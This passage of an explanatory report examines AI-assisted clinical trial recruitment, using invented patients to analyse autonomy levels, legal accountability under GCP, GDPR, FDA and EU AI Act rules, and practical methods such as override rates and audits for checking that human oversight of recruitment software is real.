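In a randomised study with simulated text consultations, researchers compared g-AMIE with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and with a group of primary care doctors. Both groups had to withhold advice, as g-AMIE did. The overseeing doctors strongly preferred g-AMIE's consultations, and the chatbot kept to its restrictions. However, clinicians don't normally interview patients without advising them, so the rules suited g-AMIE. The study doesn't show that the chatbot takes a better history than a doctor in an ordinary consultation.

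The approval step keeps a human in the loop in the strict sense, and the overseeing doctor would be responsible for the advice. No real patient depended on the advice, so nobody has yet had to accept that responsibility. The doctor can correct a bad plan but may not notice that the chatbot failed to ask an important question.

### What these systems have in common

| System | What the software decides alone | What people still do | How a missed case comes to light |
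|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Whether to refer the patient | Take the photographs; examine those referred | Next test, or worsening sight |
| ChestLink | That a film is normal | Read all other films; audit a sample | Audit, later scan or symptoms |
| MASAI | Whether a second radiologist reads | Read every mammogram | Cancer between screening rounds |
| Doctronic, after the first phase | Whether to renew a listed drug | Take difficult cases; review renewals afterwards | Later review, a pharmacist's query or harm to the patient |
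| g-AMIE | What to ask the patient | Approve all individual advice | Doctor's review, if the history reveals it |

The best-supported of these systems have five features in common: a narrow task, an outcome someone can check, a safe default for uncertain cases, prospective evidence and continuing audit. Doctronic has a narrow task and a safe default, but its prospective evidence is still limited. Most of these features are hard to achieve in trial recruitment.

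Retinal software makes the same assessment of every patient, whereas a recruitment tool gets new criteria with each trial. Good results on one set of criteria do not guarantee good results on the next, as ChatGPT's uneven performance across the Erlangen protocols showed. Some individual criteria are narrow enough for good results to carry over. Many diabetes trials set limits on HbA1c, and software that reads that value correctly for Anna's trial will probably do so for another. By contrast, whether a past heart attack was "recent" depends on the trial's time limit and on what the notes contain.

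Checking the outcome is harder still. MASAI's researchers could count missed cancers because a cancer that screening overlooks is eventually diagnosed. An eligible patient whom a recruitment filter rejects usually continues with ordinary care, and nothing in her later record shows that she was missed. The nearest equivalent of an interval cancer is a patient who enrols through a doctor's referral after the software has rejected her. A site could easily count such patients, and a high count could indicate a poor filter. But the count would leave out everyone whose doctor also failed to think of the trial, so a low count would not show that the filter works well.

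All the clinical systems send uncertain cases to a person. Recruitment software can do the same, and tools with deferral already do, but staff then have more charts to read. Suppose the filter in the earlier example of 10,000 patients were as cautious as ChestLink was in Denmark. It would discard 28% of the 9,600 ineligible patients and about four of the 400 eligible ones. Staff would still have to read about 7,300 charts. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 2,440 hours, compared with 3,333 for all 10,000. Many ineligible patients are easier to recognise than a normal X-ray, so a real filter might do better, but filters save time partly by discarding patients more freely than ChestLink clears X-rays.

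A safe default also works only if the software can detect when it is uncertain. Blur in a photograph of the retina is visible, but the note about Anna's heart attack is legible and may show no sign of being outdated. Missing records cause the same problem in recruitment as missing blood tests do in Utah.

Trial recruitment tools have more prospective evidence than Doctronic because of MAPS-LLM. But MAPS-LLM did not measure missed cases, as the IDx-DR and MASAI researchers did. Results from one heart failure trial also don't show how well these tools would work for the hundreds of other protocols that a hospital might screen for.

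Ongoing audit is the easiest condition to meet because staff can read a sample of discarded charts at any time, though the sample must be large enough.

### The case for more autonomy at prescreening

A prescreening decision affects patients less directly than the decisions IDx-DR, ChestLink and Doctronic make, because it doesn't diagnose anyone or prescribe a drug. A patient listed by mistake still goes through every later check before any treatment, and while the trial is open, a later search can still find a patient who was wrongly discarded. Utah requires more evidence when the potential harm is greater and harder to reverse. By that standard, prescreening ought to qualify for autonomy sooner than prescribing.

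The AI should also be compared with what people do now. The Utah office argues in its memorandum that doctors covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states are allowed to issue some refills based on the dispensing history alone. Requiring the AI to have the full record would hold it to a standard that existing services don't meet. The argument is stronger in recruitment, because without a filter staff would never open most of the charts.

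### The case against

A reversible error won't be corrected if nobody knows about it. Running the software again next week won't help Anna, because it will find the same note and reject her for the same reason. Patients whose cancer is progressing may also be unable to wait another week.

Patients are also less able to challenge a decision about trial eligibility. Someone who renews a prescription through Doctronic knows she is dealing with software and can ask for a human doctor at any point, and a woman who attends breast screening expects a result. But Anna doesn't know that anyone considered her for a trial, so she can't question the answer, ask for a second opinion or mention the discharge letter.

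The Utah memorandum weakens the comparison with current practice by acknowledging that a pharmacist or emergency doctor who lacks the full record has other information, such as a conversation or a physical examination, that an automated exchange of text doesn't provide. Trial coordinators also know things that aren't in the notes, and seeing a patient may prompt a doctor to think of a trial. A site that came to depend on a filter might lose some of those referrals, which are the easiest way to notice that the filter is missing eligible patients.

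In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the law professor Michelle Mello warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone first intended, though she judges most of Doctronic's drugs to be low risk. A hospital that accepts automatic exclusion based on an HbA1c value could easily extend it to anything the model reads in a note, since the software and the screen would look the same.

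The case for autonomy is convincing when laboratory values or diagnosis codes plainly rule a patient out and the disease leaves time to correct a mistake. It is much weaker when the exclusion depends on free text, and weakest in fast-moving cancers. MASAI suggests a compromise for the patients in between. A score could determine whether one person or two read a chart, or whether someone reads it in full or only checks a detail such as the date of a heart attack, but at least one person would still look at each of these charts.

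## Who is accountable when an AI-assisted recruitment decision is wrong?

If a recruitment tool helps to enrol the wrong patient, the investigator is formally responsible, even when the software made the first mistake. There may be nobody to hold responsible when the tool leaves out an eligible patient, because a site usually breaks no rule by not inviting someone to a trial.

### A patient who should not have been enrolled

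Suppose that Paul, another invented patient, applies for the same diabetes trial as Anna, but his heart attack was only three months ago, which is too recent for him to be eligible. The letter about the heart attack came from another hospital as a scanned attachment. The tool did not read the attachment and reports no recent heart attack. The coordinator, who has 40 charts to finish that afternoon, confirms the tool's answer. The investigator signs the eligibility form, Paul starts the trial drug, and two weeks later he has a second heart attack.

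Most of the duties in this case come from good clinical practice, the standard that drug regulators agree through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The current text, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), covers trials of medicines whose results will go to regulators. Its principles and main annex took effect in the EU in July 2025.

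**The investigator** must follow the protocol, and enrolling Paul departed from it. Investigators may delegate tasks to "other persons or parties", but they keep ultimate responsibility and must supervise the work in proportion to the risk. They must also check that these people are qualified and keep a record of who does what. A program has no qualifications and cannot take on a duty, so it is most naturally read as equipment the investigator's team uses. The investigator must also review outside data that affect eligibility, including other institutions' records such as Paul's letter. In the United States, the FDA can send a warning letter to an investigator who enrols ineligible patients. If an investigator breaks the rules repeatedly or deliberately, the FDA can bar them from receiving experimental drugs.

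**The coordinator** must do her delegated task with reasonable care. A court would ask what a careful coordinator would have done with the same tool and amount of time. Her employer usually pays any damages, though she could still face discipline. Under the guideline, the investigator should also have enough time and qualified staff, so assigning her 40 charts counts against the people who set her workload.

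**The sponsor**, the company or institution responsible for starting and managing the trial, must look for risks in participant selection and in the trial's software. Its monitors verify that the site enrols only eligible people, though they may check only samples of the data. After a serious breach, the sponsor must find the cause and, where the rules require it, tell the regulator or ethics committee. Even if the sponsor suggested the software company, the investigator has the final say on whether to use it and remains responsible for the work.

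**The hospital** has duties that depend on who introduced the tool. In a presentation published by the European Medicines Agency, Bregnhoj explains that sponsors are responsible for the computerised systems they put in place. The investigator and hospital must make sure that someone has validated any system the site introduces specifically for trials, even if another company built it. Validation means showing that a system does what it is meant to do, and it covers settings made for one protocol. Each new set of eligibility criteria is arguably such a setting. If so, the vendor's general accuracy figure would not be enough, and Paul's hospital would have to say whether anyone had tested the tool on scanned letters.

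**The ethics committee** reviews information on the recruitment process before the trial starts, but it can question the tool only if the application mentions the tool. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* notes that software can influence a trial by producing prescreening lists without appearing in the protocol as something under study.

**The vendor** has no direct duty to Paul under the guideline. If it performs trial tasks as a service provider, it should manage the quality of its work and report incidents to the sponsor, but the investigator or sponsor who engaged it remains responsible. Paul's other option is a product liability claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It would require Paul to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not that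 the vendor was careless. The vendor would probably reply that it had instructed the staff using the tool to check scanned documents. US courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product.

Separately, the sponsor's policies must address the cost of treating trial injuries such as Paul's, and EU law requires member states to have a compensation system for them. US rules for trials with more than minimal risk require only that the consent form explain whether any compensation is available. Where the law requires the sponsor to insure or indemnify the investigator and hospital, the guideline excludes claims arising from malpractice or negligence. If a court found that confirming the answer without opening the letter was negligent, the sponsor's cover could therefore exclude the mistake that let Paul into the trial. The consent form may not release the investigator, the hospital,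 the sponsor or their service providers from liability for negligence.

### A patient who never hears about the trial

Anna is in the opposite position, because the tool excluded her although she was eligible.

None of the checks that might have caught Paul's case covers Anna's. Monitors verify that enrolled participants are eligible, but the guideline does not require them to check for eligible patients who never had a chance to enrol. They also review recruitment rates, which would reveal a filter that discards nearly everyone, but not the loss of a single patient like Anna. Leaving her out is not a protocol deviation either, because eligibility criteria determine who may join and do not entitle anyone to an invitation.

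Under the guideline, trial designers should not exclude groups of people unnecessarily, and participants should represent the population that will use the drug. These provisions protect groups, so if a tool consistently overlooked patients whose notes came through an interpreter, the sponsor would have a problem with the trial's quality and the hospital might have one under discrimination law. But someone would first have to notice the pattern, which a single patient cannot do.

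Even if Anna found out, she would have difficulty winning damages. In a negligence case she would need to show that someone had a duty to consider her for the trial, failed in it, and harmed her as a result. Suppose half the participants receive the new drug and it prevents a serious complication in one in ten of them. Her chance of benefiting was then 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%, before allowing for the chance that she would have declined or failed formal screening. Courts normally require a probability above 50% that the mistake caused the harm, and 5% is far below that.

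Some legal systems compensate patients for a lost chance, but they disagree about when. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords rejected the claim of an English patient whose late cancer diagnosis had cut his chance of survival from 42% to 25%. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed compensation for a lost chance in medical malpractice cases. In both cases a doctor had failed to diagnose an existing disease, and the duty to diagnose is much clearer than a duty to tell patients about research. A patient with advanced cancer and no remaining treatment would have a more sympathetic case than Anna, but would face the same questions about duty and causation.

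This difference gives sites an incentive to exclude patients. A coordinator who lets Paul through may have to explain herself to the investigator, the sponsor, a regulator and a court, but if she accepts Anna's exclusion, she will probably never hear of it again. When she is unsure, saying no is safer for her, which fits the San Antonio team's explanation that busy reviewers tend to exclude borderline patients.

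### When a score is already a decision

European data protection law might give Anna a right to object even if she could not win damages. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that predicted whether the applicant would repay. SCHUFA argued that it supplied only a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would lack legal protection, because the lender could not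 explain the score and the agency could say it had refused nobody.

The SCHUFA judgment matters most for patients whose results a coordinator sees. A hospital might argue that Article 22 cannot apply because the coordinator makes the final decision. After SCHUFA, whether that argument holds depends on how she uses the score. If she follows it almost every time, the score may already be the decision. Records of how often staff overturn the software, and of what they looked at before they did, would be good evidence either way.

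When a filter hides patients, the processing is fully automated even without the SCHUFA argument. It is still unclear whether losing the chance to join a trial is a significant enough effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and fully automated job recruitment as examples of significant effects. A trial that may be a cancer patient's last option seems at least as important as a loan. Anna has a weaker argument because she keeps her usual diabetes treatment.

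If Article 22 does apply, the hospital would need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest, along with safeguards, because the decision uses health data. A filter normally reads records before anyone approaches the patient, so consent would often be missing. The hospital would also have to tell patients that it makes such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic behind them. Anna would then at least know that there was a decision to ask about.

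### The FDA's rules for software and for evidence

US law approaches the question through the software's purpose. Congress decided in 2016 that some software for clinicians is not a medical device, which keeps it outside the FDA's device rules. Such software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
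3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition would be a useful standard for recruitment. A tool that shows the dated discharge letter beside the heart attack criterion would have a good chance of meeting it. A filter would fail for the patients it hides, since a coordinator cannot review the basis for a decision she never sees. However, the condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a tool could meet it even if staff had too little time to read the evidence.

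This test probably doesn't apply to most recruitment tools, because checking whether someone fits a protocol is not diagnosis or treatment, and software without such a medical purpose is not a device. The FDA's policy on device software lists programs that help match people with suitable trials among its examples of patient software that is not a device. The boundary is less clear when a tool also makes a diagnosis, as RECTIFIER did when it contradicted a doctor's note about heart failure. If a hospital used such a result to change a patient's treatment, the software would look much more like a diagnostic device.

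The FDA also issued draft guidance in January 2025 on AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Companies would define the question the model is used to answer and the model's exact role, then assess its risk based on how much it influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more evidence the FDA would expect that the model is credible for that role.

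The FDA's draft guidance excludes AI that only makes operations more efficient, as long as it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. A vendor could describe prescreening this way. The description fits a tool that sorts charts for staff who will read all of them, but it fits poorly if an error could put a patient on a drug that is dangerous for them, or if the filter removes so many people with complicated histories that the results no longer apply to ordinary patients. On this reading, missed patients matter to the FDA when their absence distorts the evidence, though the draft does not make clear whether it covers recruitment software.

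In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles for AI in drug development. The principles call for human-centred design, a clear context of use and checks in proportion to risk. They cover the whole life of a medicine, including clinical trials, so a recruitment tool that shapes who enters a trial falls within their scope. They are not binding and do not determine who is liable when something goes wrong.

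### Is a trial-matching tool high-risk in the EU?

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

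- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- intervene in the system or stop it

The fourth ability is the hardest to reconcile with a filter, because the coordinator cannot reverse an exclusion that the software does not show her.

These duties are not yet in force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, it postponed the high-risk obligations for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

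It is uncertain whether the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will ever apply to trial matching. Medrio's *How the EU AI Act Affects Clinical Trials*, a guide from a software vendor, lists patient recruitment among the uses that are likely to be high-risk. The Act's own list includes "recruitment" under employment, where it means hiring, so a trial-matching tool would have to qualify as high-risk in another way.

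One way a recruitment tool can be high-risk is as a medical device. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission explains that a regulated product is high-risk only if an outside body must assess it before sale. European device rules generally require this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. But a tool that only compares patient records with a trial protocol may not be a medical device, for the same reason as in the United States.

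The other way is through a category for public services, which covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives no example about trials in this category, but several of its examples resemble how recruitment tools work.

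| Commission's example | High-risk? | Nearest recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting people to preventive screening after evaluating whether they are eligible | Yes | Software that checks criteria and contacts those who pass |
| Assessing healthcare applications to see which need an in-depth examination | Yes, even if a case handler forwards them | A filter before the coordinator's full review |
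| Finding people who need preventive care, without judging eligibility or influencing access | No | A list of possible candidates that excludes nobody |
| Summarising medical reports that a case handler must review | No, because the task is narrow | Assisted reading of every chart |

The resemblance helps only if joining a trial counts as receiving an essential public service. The guidelines describe these as services people need to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living. Joining a trial may not qualify, because a trial exists mainly to answer a scientific question and a private hospital may not be acting for a public authority. The Act also exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A company that sells matching software to hospitals could try to rely on that exemption, though a product that also steers patients towards treatment is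 not solely for research.

A stand-alone matching tool is probably not high-risk unless it is also a medical device or a public health service uses it to control access to care, but the law is unsettled. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

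The draft is clearer that if a system's purpose is on the high-risk list, a provider cannot escape the classification "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Human review can help to show that the software does only a narrow or preparatory task and is therefore exempt. But the exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which includes using personal data to evaluate their health. It would be hard to argue that a tool that scores patients against medical criteria does not profile them.

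### Does the reviewer take the blame?

All these rules depend on a person somewhere in the process. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can end up protecting the technology by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

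Paul's coordinator fits the description. She did not choose the software, set its cut-off or decide how many charts to review in an afternoon. The tool gave her a confident answer and no sign that it had skipped the scanned letter. But her name is on the form, so an inspector will see her decision long before anyone asks how the vendor's software handles attachments. If the hospital gave her one minute per chart, her review was oversight in name only, but it still made her answerable for the decision.

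Experiments with mock jurors support part of the objection. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, described a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When there was no AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share rose to about 73% when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it, but fell only to 50% when the AI had missed it too. An AI that made the same mistake therefore gave the radiologist little protection.

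In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults about doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice before a patient was harmed. People judged doctors more favourably for giving standard care and for following the AI. Doctors advised to give standard care were judged more favourably if they accepted the advice, but those advised to depart from standard care gained no similar protection by rejecting it.

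Neither experiment proves that the blame is unfair. The radiologist in the first one could see the whole scan, so he had far more control than Elish's operators. Mock jurors decide from short descriptions, without expert testimony or a judge's instructions. Although neither study involved trial recruitment, both findings give a reviewer a reason to agree with the software, whatever she thinks of it. In recruitment, that reason is strongest for exclusions, because agreeing with one carries almost no legal risk.

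The best reply is that patients are safer when one clinician is responsible for everything. If the vendor were responsible for reading the record, the coordinator for checking that reading and the investigator for the final signature, each could assume that another had checked the record for heart attacks. Paul would also have to work out which of them to sue. Good clinical practice avoids this by keeping the investigator responsible for every task she delegates, which gives her a strong reason to refuse a tool she does not trust.

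Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, make a version of this argument for software that diagnoses or treats patients. They compare it with nurse practitioners, who work independently in some US states and under a doctor's supervision in others. They propose that the FDA assign each product to one of three levels: independent, collaborative or supervised. For collaborative and supervised products, a doctor at the practice who works in the same specialty and is trained to oversee the product would sign a protocol setting out how oversight works and which functions are switched on. A regulator could revoke the protocol after complaints.

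They give practical reasons for involving a doctor. Patients would struggle to judge whether software performed well, and the FDA estimates that only 0.5% of incidents with medical devices are reported. A doctor could also stop unsafe care before it reached the patient. These reasons also apply to wrong enrolments, where the investigator can still stop Paul from taking the drug.

The comparison with nurses also has a weakness. Morrell and colleagues cite a systematic review which concluded that letting nurse practitioners work independently improved access to care without lowering its quality. That is evidence about when supervision is unnecessary, not about whether supervising software works. Removing the doctor would also leave a gap in accountability that doesn't arise with nurses, because software, unlike an independent nurse, has no licence to lose and doesn't answer to a state board.

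The objection and the reply mostly concern different people, which makes them easier to reconcile. Elish's argument is strongest for the coordinator, while the case for undivided responsibility is about the investigator. Paul can have one person who answers to him for his safety while the hospital and vendor still bear the consequences of an untested tool or an impossible workload. But this is fair only if the investigator has real control. The ICH guideline gives her the final say over service providers who support her work, and a hospital that imposes a tool on her takes away that control while leaving her with the responsibility.

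Undivided responsibility helps Anna much less. The investigator is responsible for the people she enrols and the tasks she delegates, but a filter that the hospital runs across all its records may exclude people before her team is involved. A hospital could make the investigator responsible for exclusions too, but this would mean little unless she could see who had been excluded and had the staff to check some of them.

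## How much oversight should a recruitment tool have, and how can a site check that it works?

An investigator can take responsibility for a tool's exclusions only if someone checks them, and no site has enough staff to check everything. In *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz propose that the amount of checking should depend on both how far the software acts by itself and how much its output can affect the trial.

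### Autonomy and impact together

Their autonomy scale has four levels, from lowest to highest: administrative support, such as summarising a protocol; decision support, such as listing patients who may qualify; semi-automated work, such as prescreening with rules for passing cases to a person; and autonomous action, such as excluding a patient without review. Trial impact also has four levels: low (scheduling and internal summaries), moderate (prescreening lists), high (support for eligibility decisions, messages about consent) and critical (autonomous inclusion or exclusion).

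The requirements increase along both scales. Administrative drafts need a human reader and a note of the version. Decision support needs validation, a rule for overriding the software and a documented final decision by a person. Semi-automated tools need written procedures, thresholds, an audit trail and a way to handle difficult cases. At the top of either scale, Wójcik and colleagues generally advise against using AI.

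How much oversight a tool gets should depend on the harm its mistakes could cause as well as on its autonomy. A program that drafts internal summaries and one that drafts explanations of the trial for patients both produce only drafts, but a mistake in an explanation could mislead a patient about what she is agreeing to.

Wójcik and colleagues set requirements for each level of each scale but not for the 16 combinations, so a site has to combine the requirements itself. The natural reading is that the stricter requirement applies. The invented filter at Anna's clinic is decision support with moderate impact for the patients it lists. For those it hides, it is autonomous action with critical impact, which they advise against.

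A separate score from 0 to 8 measures how mature the evidence is for each use of AI, with up to two points each for the type of study, the realism of the data, testing inside a working process, and reporting of oversight. Accuracy earns no points because the score is meant to help judge whether an accurate tool is ready for use. Recruitment and eligibility assessment scored 6, the highest of seven uses but still below the top band of 7 to 8. AI for consent and patient education scored 3.

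Wójcik and colleagues explain that recruitment's score fell short because nobody had tested the tools inside a live trial and studies only partly reported oversight. MAPS-LLM did test a filter in live recruitment, but one trial might not raise the score, because it reflects the bulk of the evidence rather than the best study.

The framework's developers acknowledge that it is unvalidated. They developed it without consulting site staff, sponsors or regulators, and nobody has tested whether sites that follow it make fewer mistakes. It is therefore best used as a checklist.

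### From research to routine use

The framework has three stages. In research use, the tool's output may not influence any decision in a trial.

Before a supervised pilot, the site tests the tool on the site's past records against a documented set of correct answers. The site and sponsor agree on the acceptance thresholds before the test because, according to Wójcik and colleagues, a threshold chosen after seeing the results is not valid. In the pilot, the tool runs alongside the usual screening, and a person reviews every output that concerns eligibility. The pilot stops if the tool misses its thresholds, if an unreviewed output enters the trial's documents, or if an error affects eligibility or safety.

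The site can begin controlled use once the tool has met the thresholds in the pilot and again on a sample of new patients. If the tool later falls below them, the site returns it to pilot conditions. The site suspends the tool if there is a security incident, if the model is changed without a new validation, or if the sponsor withdraws its agreement.

The parallel run is the stage most likely to help Anna, because staff still screen patients whom the software would exclude. If the software rejects her but the coordinator judges her eligible, the disagreement reveals the error while she can still join the trial. This works only for charts that staff have time to read.

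The pilot, however, allows no ineligible patients in the site's screening log but sets no limit on missed patients. For those, the site only has to report the tool's sensitivity and compare it with current practice. The zero limit is hard to apply literally, because formal screening exists partly to find people who do not qualify. It makes more sense if it covers only patients whose records already showed that they were ineligible. A site that enforced this limit without setting one for missed patients would have a reason to make the software stricter, which would cause it to miss more eligible patients.

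Duke's health system already uses staged approval for Scout, a language model that searches and summarises patient records. Staff create reusable tasks for Scout, and each task starts in a trial with about one to five users. To move beyond the trial, a task must succeed more than 85% of the time on accuracy, completeness and relevance, across at least five patient cases (*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, 2026).

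Setting the figure beforehand is good practice, but five cases are very few. If each case counts as a pass or a failure, five passes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. A recruitment site would need many more cases, including enough eligible patients to measure sensitivity.

### Who looks at the rejected patients?

Guides for sites agree that people should be able to check a tool's recommendations, but they differ on checking the patients it rejects. CT:IQ calls it best practice to review recommended patients before going further, but says only that a list of excluded patients "could be reviewed" for unintended exclusions. For commercial software whose training data a site cannot inspect, CT:IQ considers it especially important to look for worrying trends in who was included and excluded. Such a review might show that a tool rejects too many patients who need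 an interpreter, but it would not identify an individual patient such as Anna.

In *Use of AI as a Research Recruitment Tool*, Rentzepis, Snyder and colleagues (2026) propose an ethics framework covering five domains of recruitment and note that formal guidance is still limited. Three of the four authors also led the task force behind the MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), which includes a checklist for AI used in running a study. The checklist covers whether the protocol describes the AI's role, how the site has validated it, who is accountable, and whether people can review or override its decisions.

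The MRCT Center focuses on the plan for oversight, while CT:IQ is more specific about which patients staff should check. A site could meet the MRCT Center's point about overriding by providing an override button, even if staff never used it. The MRCT Center adds that this use of AI may fall outside an ethics committee's remit, in which case the study team might be the only people who see the answers.

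*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* takes the strictest position, arguing that no system should deny patients a clinician's review without human verification or a chance to appeal. Wójcik and colleagues require people to review every eligibility output, which has much the same effect if "output" includes a rejection.

The strict position, taken literally, would rule out most filters. Yet manual screening also leaves patients unreviewed when staff run out of time, and none of these guides forbids that. A workable compromise is to keep every rejected patient on a list that staff can open, audit a sample, and let any patient or doctor ask for a full check. Patients can ask only if they know about the search, so the clinic would have to tell them.

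### Three tools, three arrangements

The table applies these ideas to three tools. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Ranked list for a tumour board | Filter that hides patients | Chatbot that contacts patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The board, which also sees the clinicians' own search | A coordinator for listed patients; a second reader for a sample of hidden ones | A coordinator, who approves first messages and decides every exclusion |
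| Records | Both lists, the board's choices and reasons, the software version and the trial list used | For each hidden patient, the deciding criterion, the passage and its date, the score and the software version | Approved wording, full conversations and the time until a person replied |
| Audit | The usual search, for every case at first and later for a sample | Charts near the cut-off and a random sample of the rest | Calls to a sample of people whom staff excluded on the basis of their answers |
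| Threshold agreed beforehand | Software finds 80% of the trials that clinicians find and the board chooses | Sensitivity at least as high as current screening, tested for each protocol | Staff answer every request for a person within one working day |
| Switched off when | The model changes without a new local test, or suggestions include closed trials | An audit finds too many missed patients, or the model or criteria change without a new test | It gives medical advice, contacts someone who has opted out or exposes private data |

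**The ranked list** needs the least new oversight, because a board of specialists already discusses each patient. The risk is that clinicians may stop searching for themselves. At the Illinois tumour board, TrialGPT 2.0 found only eight of the 17 chosen trials that the usual search had found. This is below the 80% threshold, so the usual search would have continued for every patient, even though the software added many useful trials.

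The records need to identify the exact system that produced each list. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* treats any substantive change to the model, instructions, search method, trial list or matching policy as a new version that needs local testing. The Illinois trial list changed every week, so a site has to decide in advance which changes are substantive. It should also expect to repeat the test eventually, because the provider may withdraw GPT-4.1, the main model in that study.

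**The filter** needs the most oversight because switching it off stops further exclusions but does not bring back the patients it has already hidden. The site also has to rescreen everyone the faulty version rejected, starting with those whose disease is progressing. The filter should therefore keep a record for every patient it hides. Duke logs each use of Scout with the response, citations and user feedback, partly to identify affected users when a defect appears. A recruitment log could identify affected patients in the same way. In Anna's case, it would show that the filter based its decision on a note with no date for the heart attack.

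**The chatbot** sends messages that staff cannot take back, whereas a coordinator can remove a name from a list. The Illinois board dropped one referred case because the patient had died before the meeting. A chatbot using an outdated record could send a trial invitation to such a patient's family.

Approving the first message deals with part of this risk, and later messages can use wording that the ethics committee has approved. Wójcik and colleagues also want patient-facing AI to disclose that it is AI and to pass difficult questions to staff. CT:IQ warns that site staff may miss or ignore the first contacts a chatbot collects, and that some people will want a human alternative. The one-day limit in the table addresses both points.

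A chatbot should not exclude patients from a trial by itself. In *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Qian proposes using information from patient conversations to support recruitment staff rather than to decide eligibility. A coordinator would then see an unclear answer before anyone excluded the patient.

A site cannot act on a condition for switching off a tool unless it has the right to switch the tool off. Sponsors often choose the software, so Wójcik and colleagues advise sites to agree on the right to suspend a tool, and on access to its audit log, before the first use.

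### Telling real oversight from nominal oversight

A written oversight plan does not show that anyone is checking the tool's recommendations. For example, *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* presents its system as meeting seven ethical elements for AI recruitment. It addresses safety, oversight and accountability by limiting the software to recommendations and leaving final decisions to clinicians. That description could also fit many other products, including some whose recommendations staff always accept. A site can check for oversight with four measurements that are harder to satisfy with a written statement alone.

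**Time per review.** If the median time per chart falls from 20 minutes to two, the tool may have made the evidence easier to find, or the coordinator may have stopped checking the source documents. Counting how many she opens helps to show which. Qian also suggests counting requests for missing documents, which a coordinator is unlikely to make if she reads only the tool's summary.

The **override rate** is the share of the software's answers that reviewers change. Suppose the software is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer corrects half of its errors. The chance that she changes nothing in 100 cases is 0.6%, so a rate of zero is a clear warning. If the software is wrong only 2% of the time, the chance is 37%, and a rate of zero means little.

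*ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for software that coordinates care, uses a similar warning. A review starts immediately when the part of the system that criticises proposed actions rejects almost none of them. The paper accepts that high agreement can be normal once a system has adapted to local procedures, so the warning is a reason to investigate and does not prove a fault.

An override rate that looks reasonable can also mislead. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of the errors and overturns 3% of the right answers changes 7.7% of all answers. A reviewer who corrects no errors and overturns 8.6% of the right answers changes the same share. A second person has to check a sample of the overrides to tell these reviewers apart.

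A site can test its reviewers by adding deliberate errors to the tool's output and counting how many they catch. It can test the software by regularly running a fixed set of cases with known answers. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends this for language models that grade other models' work, with an alert when performance differs from its starting level by more than 5%. For a recruitment tool tested on 40 eligible patients, three extra misses would trigger the alert. The fixed set can reveal that a vendor has changed the model, but it can't detect changes in how doctors write their notes.

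The number of **misses found by audit** is the only measurement that covers patients nobody reviewed. Because auditors can overlook eligible patients too, the site should add a few charts of patients known to be eligible to the sample without telling the auditor. If the auditor rejects those charts, an audit that finds no misses is little evidence that the tool caught every eligible patient.

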